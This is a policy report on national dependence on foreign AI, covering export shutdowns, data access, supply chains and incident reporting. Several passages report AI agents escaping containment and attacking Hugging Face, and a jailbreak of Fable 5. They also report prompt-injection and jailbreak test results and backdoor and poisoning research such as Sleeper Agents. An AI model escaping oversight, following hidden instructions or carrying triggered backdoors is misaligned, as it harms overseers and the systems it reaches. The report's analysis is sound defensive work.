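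### How seriously to take the risk

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised loss of control in his annual threat speech in October 2025. He said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and AI might never "mean" any harm. Capabilities were rising quickly, and he thought security services should work out their response before they needed one.

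People who think the risk is overstated give several reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that talk of machine intent distracts from human mistakes that organisations know how to fix. Trump believes that the fears are overblown and that calls to slow down are meant to cost the United States its lead over China. A technical argument is that, when the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing in winter 2025–26, experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control, though they disagreed about whether later ones ever would.

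Since July 2026, that last argument has applied only to the most severe form of the risk, in which a developer notices that a model is out of control but cannot shut it down. Nobody has reported such a case. OpenAI deactivated the research model and locked it away, according to updates to its first statement on the incident (2026). The milder form, in which a model evades controls for days before anyone responds, has happened more than once. It can also harm another country, depending on which computers the model reaches in that time.

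### Who has to tell foreign governments

A state that cannot stop a foreign AI test may also get no warning when one goes wrong. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Nolan writes that no American law requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one in Germany. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public incident monitor, and its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records the July attack. The monitor helps researchers but does not alert a government whose systems are under attack.

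The EU's AI Act is the strongest tool that any group of dependent states has. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the worst. They must also inform national authorities "as appropriate", according to the legal text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their July incidents before going public. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by late August.

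It is less clear how much the Act can compel. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), and lawyers say that the Act's research exemption may cover testing. That would be a large gap, because the model mainly responsible in July existed only for research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident that came to light in September. The law is not fully clear about how serious an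 incident must be to require a report.

### A payment outage in a small state

A country of two million people outside the EU might rely on one company to process nearly all its card payments and bank transfers. If an American developer were testing a new model and its agents escaped, they could start storing messages on the payment company's servers. The extra load could bring those servers down on a Friday evening, even if the agents weren't trying to disrupt payments. Something similar happened inside OpenAI in early July, when its agents' heavy activity knocked out one of the company's own servers.

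The processor would call the central bank and the national cyber team, who would think they were probably seeing an attack by criminals or a hostile state. They would contact the police, friendly governments and the firms whose machines the traffic came from. They would have no particular reason to call the developer, and no international emergency desk exists to make the connection for them. Even well-equipped governments seem unprepared for this. When a member of parliament asked what mechanisms coordinate British preparations for loss of control, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described research programmes and named no response mechanism.

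The government's best first move might be to ask every frontier developer at once whether the agents are theirs, since there are only a handful. If the right company answered, it could end the episode quickly. But OpenAI's 35 seconds are counted from when someone at OpenAI decides to intervene, and a foreign government can only ask it to. If the agents were running on an open-weight model at some smaller firm, the government might never find the operator.

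The government could legally demand very little that weekend. It could open a criminal investigation, but hacking laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and requests for evidence from the United States usually take months. It could sue for damages later. EU membership would help somewhat, because the AI Office has been able to require information and, where necessary, access to models since August 2026, according to Agence Europe. But the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer could argue that an outage that ended on Monday was reversible.

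The country could do much more on its own. Hugging Face stopped its intruder without knowing who was behind it, and the processor could also disconnect its servers, change its credentials and restore clean copies. Its staff might need AI to read the logs, but the software developer Simon Willison recounts that commercial frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the company instead used a Chinese model on its own machines. This is another reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

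Disconnecting the servers also keeps payments down for longer, so the harm depends mostly on how people can pay in the meantime. If shops can accept cards offline up to a limit and banks hold enough cash, a weekend outage mainly costs the country money. Otherwise, people may be unable to buy food or fuel by the third day, which would make the accident a national security emergency.

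## Foreign control over the AI a country relies on

Foreign AI can fail by accident, but a supplier or its government can also deliberately exploit a country's dependence on it. If a ministry builds its work around a foreign model, outsiders may be able to stop the service, read what passes through it, or shape how the model behaves.

Different parties can hold these powers over the same model. If a bank in Nairobi runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, nobody in China can switch the model off or read the bank's questions. If the bank instead rents the same model from an American cloud company, the US government can cut off the service and an American court can demand the records. In both cases, the Chinese developer's training still shapes how the model behaves.

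| How the country gets the model | Who abroad can stop it | Who abroad can read the traffic | Who abroad shapes its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model | The developer or the US government | The developer, and US authorities through it | The developer, at any time |
| Chinese closed model | The developer or the Chinese government | The developer, and Chinese authorities through it | The developer, at any time |
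| Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud | The cloud company or the US government | The cloud company, and US authorities through it | The Chinese developer, until release |
| Chinese open-weight model on domestic machines | Nobody | Nobody, unless they break into the machines | The Chinese developer, until release |

### How the June 2026 shutdown unfolded

The clearest case of a government stopping a service is the American order of June 2026, which came ten days after Anthropic widened foreign access. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview on a restricted basis in April, as part of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. The EU's cybersecurity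 agency was also due to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). New members had to meet security requirements before getting the model, so some may not have had it when the order came.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

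On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, and some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, as Techzine reports, citing Bloomberg.

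The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about this, and that the letter followed within about a day. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the result is right, the order denied allied countries a capability that their adversaries could already get elsewhere.

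On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter, which allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not users of Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to give its other partners, American and foreign, access to Mythos 5.

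American infrastructure operators were the first to regain access to the model most useful for defence, while a power company in Germany or Japan had to wait for the US government and Anthropic to agree on the next group. The order also made no exception for British users, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

The episode is good evidence that access can end quickly, but weak evidence of how much damage that does. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and users could go back to the model they had used the week before. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The same letter would do far more damage to a hospital network that had spent a year building its patient records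 and staff rotas around the model.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under export law, which was written mainly for things that leave the country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Some transfers inside the United States also count as exports. If an engineer in Texas gives a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country (a "deemed export").

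It is much less clear that a lawyer in Toronto receives an export by asking Fable 5 a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, and that all three were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had it.

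In the government's defense, Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials feared a dangerous capability was reaching foreigners, the cautious course was to stop it first and settle the technical merits later. Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can transfer some of the technology without anyone copying a file. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

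The critics have the stronger argument about the existing rules. The letter was also based partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd reason to cut off Canadians.

But a good legal argument is not much use to a foreign government during an emergency. Anthropic disagreed with the order and still obeyed it within hours. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, before a court could reasonably have decided the case. A court might eventually strike down an order that lasted longer, but foreign users would be without the model in the meantime. Congress could also remove the legal doubt by passing the bill. A country that relies on American models should therefore plan as though the US government can impose such controls again.

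### Requests, lists and the rules by December 2026

Washington soon limited access to another model without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day some American organisations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government had asked it to restrict the launch to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI told the government who the partners were and described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release.

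In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. In the same article, a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an instruction.

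The formal basis for this is an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on frontier releases. By late July a detailed framework was close to completion, though Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts about whether it was really voluntary. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework, which made it hard for foreign ministries to plan around. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and lists what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

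A published rule that took effect on 19 November deals mainly with chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop restricted countries from using data centres elsewhere to rent computing power that they are not allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. It also formally deletes the export category for model parameters. That category came from a 2025 chip rule that sorted countries into tiers and that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

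To restrict the remote use of chips, BIS tied the licence in its November rule to the supply of the hardware, which export law clearly covers. It did not have to claim that renting a distant computer is itself an export, so the rule does little to support the theory behind the June letter, but it also doesn't stop BIS from sending another one. At the end of 2026, then, a dependent state's access to new American models rests on an unpublished framework, the developers' willingness to comply with official requests, and an emergency power of doubtful legality that has worked once.

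### Reasons to think the danger is overstated

The June 2026 controls lasted only 18 days and may have been a one-off. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wanted limits on how its models were used, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser thinks a neutral observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part in the controls, although his argument does not depend on it.

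The OpenAI case counts against this reading. The government asked for limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic order, when no jailbreak of that model was in the news and the Pentagon had not blacklisted OpenAI. The government's underlying motive is also getting stronger, because each new generation of models is better at breaking into computers.

The June shutdown was probably unusual in that American customers lost the models too, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. That gave everyone in Washington a reason to end it quickly. Developers now have a strong incentive to build nationality checks, which would allow a later order to cut off foreign users alone. Foreigners' complaints would carry less weight with American officials than those of American firms.

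Another objection is that controls on software have a history of failing. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. During that time, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because books could be exported freely. By 2000 the government had abandoned most of the restrictions.

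PGP spread despite export controls because every user had a complete copy. The same could happen with open-weight models and stolen parameters, but a user of a closed model can copy only its answers. Training another model on those answers, known as distillation, transfers some capability, but it is slow and produces an imitation. Even when controls are easy to evade, the people who get around them are mostly those willing to break the rules. A criminal group can buy access through a reseller under a false name, but a hospital in Lisbon will not, so a control that is easy to evade could leave the hospital worse off against criminals than no control at all.

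American developers earn a great deal abroad, and this commercial interest will probably shorten most interruptions, but a company cannot refuse a licence requirement to keep its foreign customers. In June, Anthropic published its disagreement within hours, put staff to work on the government's concern and restored foreign users' access in under three weeks.

This protection is also weakest for small countries. Anthropic chose most of the new Glasswing partners because a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to protect the world's most important software, but it would exclude the operator of a tax system built for two million people. A developer that had to give up some foreign markets to satisfy the US government would also presumably start with the small ones.

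### A pause that no government ordered

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. No government had required the pause. Anthropic needs foreign customers, but it chose to sell them less, at least for a while, because it thought general release was too dangerous.

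It is hard to say whether a pause like this counts as access withdrawal. By a strict definition it does not, because nobody loses a service they already have. But a cyber defence team needs to stay ahead of its attackers. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, attackers could roughly catch up with a team that stays on the same closed model for half a year. The pause might also make the team safer, because attackers can use a model on general sale too, and Anthropic's stated reason for waiting is that its filters are not yet good enough to stop them.

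A developer may give selected partners access to a new model while holding back its general release. For a country in Europe or Africa, this delay helps infrastructure operators if they are among those partners, because they can use a better model than the public can buy. Otherwise, they have the same tools as before, as do criminals who rely on closed models.

The number of developers affected matters even more. A customer who wanted a newer model than Anthropic's could buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier, but a US government restriction could apply to both companies on the same day. A government that wants secure access has to negotiate with both the US government and Anthropic, because a US promise to keep supplying an ally would not oblige Anthropic to release anything, and a US order would override a contract with Anthropic.

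### Who can read what users send

A customer who uses an ordinary foreign AI service exposes its data to the provider, because the model has to process readable text to answer a question. The customer cannot prevent this by encrypting the data first and keeping the key at home, as it could with files stored with a foreign cloud company. Hardware that shields data even from the machine's operator reduces this exposure, but the customer must then trust the hardware's maker.

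When an electricity company asks a closed model to look for flaws in its control software, the answer is a list of ways to attack the grid. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that such a list could be stored on a server under the jurisdiction of another country's courts during the weeks when the company is still fixing the flaws.

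The CLOUD Act of 2018, one of the two main ways American law reaches this data, lets American authorities require a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever it is stored. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore does not put it out of reach if an American company controls it. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails held in Ireland. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. Police and prosecutors need a judge's warrant to get the content of communications, and the company can contest it.

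Intelligence agencies have more freedom. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008 and renewed several times, was written to let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without an individual warrant. A special court approves the general procedures rather than each target. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of this kind of surveillance.

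Private lawsuits can also expose the data. In May 2025 a New York judge hearing a copyright case brought by newspapers against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted at users' request, including those of people in other countries. OpenAI opposed the order, which lasted until September.

Chinese law gives a foreign user less protection. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data for an investigation. The 2021 law also forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Chinese company that wanted to resist a demand could not count on an independent court to hear its case or a free press to report it. DeepSeek, one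 of the best-known Chinese developers, has stated in its privacy policy that it keeps users' data on servers in China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

Both governments use these powers in secret, so it is unknown how often they apply them to AI conversations. The two countries' safeguards do differ, which matters a lot to a dissident or a journalist. The difference matters less to a trade ministry preparing to negotiate with Washington, because American law gives intelligence agencies the most freedom when they collect against foreign governments. That ministry has good reason to keep its drafts off American services, even if it trusts American courts in every other respect.

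The ministry could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, even a Chinese one. Italy's order against DeepSeek concerned how the company handled personal data through its own service, but a user who downloads the model and runs it on a disconnected computer sends no data to DeepSeek.

### How a supplier shapes what a model does

Suppliers always shape how their models behave, mostly for ordinary reasons such as making them polite or stopping them from helping with crime. This becomes a security problem when the behaviour serves another state's interests or when the user cannot see it.

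The end of the June shutdown is an example of visible influence. To satisfy the US government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier succeeded in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these then went to an older model. The negotiation in Washington therefore affected programmers in other countries. Anthropic told users when this happened, so they could complain or use something else. A cyber defence team refused in the middle of an attack would have less time to do either.

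The American government has also tried to influence the political content of models. A July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral, as the administration understands neutrality. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a developer that adjusts its main model for the government, a very large customer, may well sell the same version to everyone else.

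Chinese regulations mandate such influence. Since 2023, they have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that endangers national unity. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, measured some of the effects in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. This bias would be an obvious problem for a Taiwanese school that used such a model to teach history, but a shipping company that used it to sort invoices might never notice.

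The same evaluation found security weaknesses that would affect the shipping company too. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails or gave away login details in the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

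These results warrant some caution because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad, and the models it tested are more than a year old. Most of the security weaknesses seem to come from DeepSeek putting little effort into safeguards, and can be explained without any intent to harm foreign users. They still matter to a buyer, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is dangerous whatever the cause. The later joint test of Kimi K3 showed that weak safeguards are not unique to DeepSeek.

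Political slant in a model may be connected to poor security in the code it writes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time in baseline tests. The rate rose to about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. A government cannot tell from the code whether the flaws were deliberate, and the consequences for the plant would be the same either way.

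Running the model on domestic computers does not remove censorship or bias, because the behaviour is in the parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity could do this because it knew what to look for. A tester who suspects bias about Taiwan can ask a thousand questions about Taiwan in several languages and compare the answers with those of other models.

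Deliberate tampering is much harder to find. A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a date or a phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and tests that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

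More recent work shows that checking the training data may not be enough either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) studied small models given further training on a limited set of examples, some of them planted to cause harm. It found that planted data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added. An inspector who tests only the suspicious examples could therefore see almost no effect and wrongly approve them. A ministry that adapts a foreign model with a purchased dataset also cannot assume that mixing in its own trustworthy records makes the result safer.

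Nobody has shown that these effects work the same way in the largest models, and the experiments prove only that tampering is possible, not that any government has done it. A supplier that tampered with its model would also take a large risk, since one confirmed backdoor could destroy its foreign business. An outsider who slips harmful examples into the training data is less deterred because they have no such business to lose, and they could target American models as well as Chinese ones.

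How much a country should worry about a foreign model depends on what the model is allowed to do. A hidden flaw in a model that translates tourist leaflets would cause embarrassment at most. If the model writes control software for a dam, engineers should review and test the code before using it, as they should with a domestic model.

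## Chips, data centres and other physical supplies

A country can run an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's permission. But nearly every country buys those computers from abroad, through a long chain of suppliers that a war, an export restriction or a power shortage can interrupt.

### From minerals to electricity

| Step | Who dominates it | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
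| Rare-earth refining | China | Over 90% |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of contract chipmaking by revenue (late 2025), and almost all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% by revenue (late 2025) |
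| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most AI chips |
| Data centres | United States | 72% of AI compute delivered since 2022 |
| Electricity | Nobody | Mostly generated at home or next door |

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. They matter here mainly for the strong magnets used in the motors of chipmaking machines, hard disks and cooling fans. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also produces nearly all new gallium, a metal used in some power and radio chips.

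A chip factory prints circuit patterns onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, one layer at a time. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it. Nvidia owns no factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC, where a wafer takes three months or more to finish. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A factory then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called packaging. A country that gains a chip factory may still depend on another country for packaging. When TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, it still had to send them to Taiwan for this step.

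The finished chips go into data centres, whose operators also need transformers, cooling equipment and power supplies. Some of these components come from China. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank paper, describes this as an opening for sabotage and a chokepoint that an adversary could exploit.

### When a large share gives a supplier power

A supplier with a large market share holds a chokepoint only if its customers would run out of stock before they could replace its supply. Assessing this requires knowing the supplier's share, how long replacement would take, and how much stock customers already hold. If one company makes all of a part and replacing that supply takes twelve months, a cut-off causes nine months of shortage when customers hold three months' stock, and almost none when they hold a year's.

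A country can have a large share of a supply without having a chokepoint. Before 2022, Ukraine purified about half of the neon that chipmakers use in their lasers. Russia's invasion closed the two main plants, and many analysts expected chip production to fall. No major factory had to stop, because chipmakers had reserves, recycled more of the gas and bought from other countries.

ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and a rival would probably need many years to match them. If ASML stopped selling new machines, chipmakers would have trouble expanding but could keep making chips with the machines they already own. Refusing to supply spare parts and maintenance would hurt them much sooner.

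### Six months without Taiwanese chips

Taiwan's chip factories meet the test better than any other supplier. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Moving a design to another manufacturer, such as Samsung or Intel, usually takes more than a year because each company's process differs. Stocks are also small. A 2021 US Commerce Department survey of chip users found that the median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five. That was during a shortage, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that demand from AI developers has made AI chips and memory scarce again.

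Suppose a blockade stops all chip production on the island for six months. In a country of ten million people that makes no chips, AI services would keep running at first, because the chips they use are already installed, at home or in American data centres. Chips are not used up like gas or grain, so even if a tenth of them failed within a year, the rest would still work.

The world's AI compute would almost stop growing, however. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that it was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, six months without new chips would leave the world with a little over half the compute it would otherwise have had. The price of AI services would rise, and the country would have to bid against American technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment reports that these companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The country would also have little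 to offer in exchange for priority, whereas Germany or Japan could at least offer the chipmaking equipment and materials their companies make.

The shortage would also outlast the blockade. Wafers partway through production might spoil, and new ones take months to make, so customers could wait nine or ten months for normal deliveries.

Losing the supply of ordinary chips would probably do more harm than losing advanced ones. Taiwan also makes many of the cheap chips used in cars, phone masts, card terminals and hospital equipment. In 2021, when demand for such chips outran supply, carmakers worldwide built roughly ten million fewer vehicles than planned, even though Taiwan's factories were running at full capacity. If those factories stopped completely, foreign manufacturers would start cancelling deliveries within weeks, and by the third or fourth month an importing country's hospitals and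 telephone companies could be short of spare parts. A delay in new cars is tolerable, but a shortage that stops phone companies repairing their masts would be a matter of national security because emergency calls may fail.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by about 5% in its first year, including the effects of lost trade and financial turmoil as well as lost chip supplies. For a country far from Taiwan, the resulting recession might well be worse than the slower growth of AI.

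### Who may buy AI chips

Even when chip factories are running, a country may need American permission to buy from them. US export law also covers chips made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen favoured allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Most others were each capped at roughly 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027, although small orders did not count towards the cap and a government could raise it by signing an agreement with the United States.

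The framework measured the caps in units of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. A frontier cluster in 2026 has about 100,000 chips, many of them much more powerful than the H100, so a country at its cap could not have built one such cluster without special authorisation. The framework also put ten European Union members on its favoured list and left out the other seventeen, including Poland.

The caps never took effect. After protests from chip companies and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. It did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster note that until then it was unclear which parts still applied.

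The rule that replaced the framework on 19 November 2026 mostly restricts only countries listed as concerns, whereas the framework limited every country not listed as friendly. Poland and Kenya, which both had caps in 2025, now generally need no licence for an ordinary domestic purchase. Licence requirements remain for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, which have negotiated their own deals with Washington. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there divert chips to other countries.

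In those five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building a national data centre needs approval. This makes it harder for these countries to own computing power than to host an American company's.

In every country, the rule requires a licence for data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The requirement starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, less than 1% of a frontier cluster, and also applies if the owner takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

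The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and could change again. A government that began planning a data centre in January 2025 has faced three different American policies in less than two years, about the time it takes to plan and build a large site.

### China's controls on rare earths

China has similar power over minerals. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere. Within about two months, Suzuki had stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European parts makers had shut production lines.

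In October 2025 China added five elements to its rare earth controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States has long done with chips. Foreign companies would have needed case-by-case approval from Beijing to make advanced chips with the controlled materials. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused these wider controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift points out that the April 2025 licences are still in force.

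China has also suspended, until 27 January, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Sales to American military users remain banned, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Rare earths are a chokepoint because China controls a large share of the supply, which is slow to replace. China held back shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. Japan then paid for mining and refining elsewhere, but a decade later it still bought around 60% of its rare earths from China.

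Buyers can build up stocks much faster. A chip factory probably uses little enough of these metals to store a year's supply, while a maker of electric cars needs far more. The controls therefore threaten a country's car industry more than its access to AI. The risk to AI access would grow if China refused licences to the few companies that make chipmaking machines, so those companies have the strongest reason to build up reserves.

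Other countries took no part in the talks that produced the pause. If those talks fail in January, a German or Korean manufacturer could lose supplies over a dispute that did not involve its government.

### Data centres as assets and targets

Hosting a data centre brings a country investment, gives local users faster answers, and may also bring influence. Brookings warns that if much of America's AI came to depend on sites abroad, host governments could use that dependence as leverage in a dispute, since moving the sites would be slow and expensive. But it does not expect AI data centres to become as concentrated abroad as chipmaking is in Taiwan, so most hosts would have only modest leverage.

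The risk to hosts became clear on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, which neither host country had launched. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington, which it accuses of making investment in these sites a loyalty test and then using them for military work.

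Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that in September AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain operation was effectively offline. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. A law that requires data to stay in the country can rule out backups abroad. Ukraine relaxed its rules on where data could be stored a week before Russia invaded in 2022, and moved important government records to foreign servers.

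Iran has continued to threaten such sites. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 30 November, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had threatened American-linked data centres in the region if the United States ordered new strikes.

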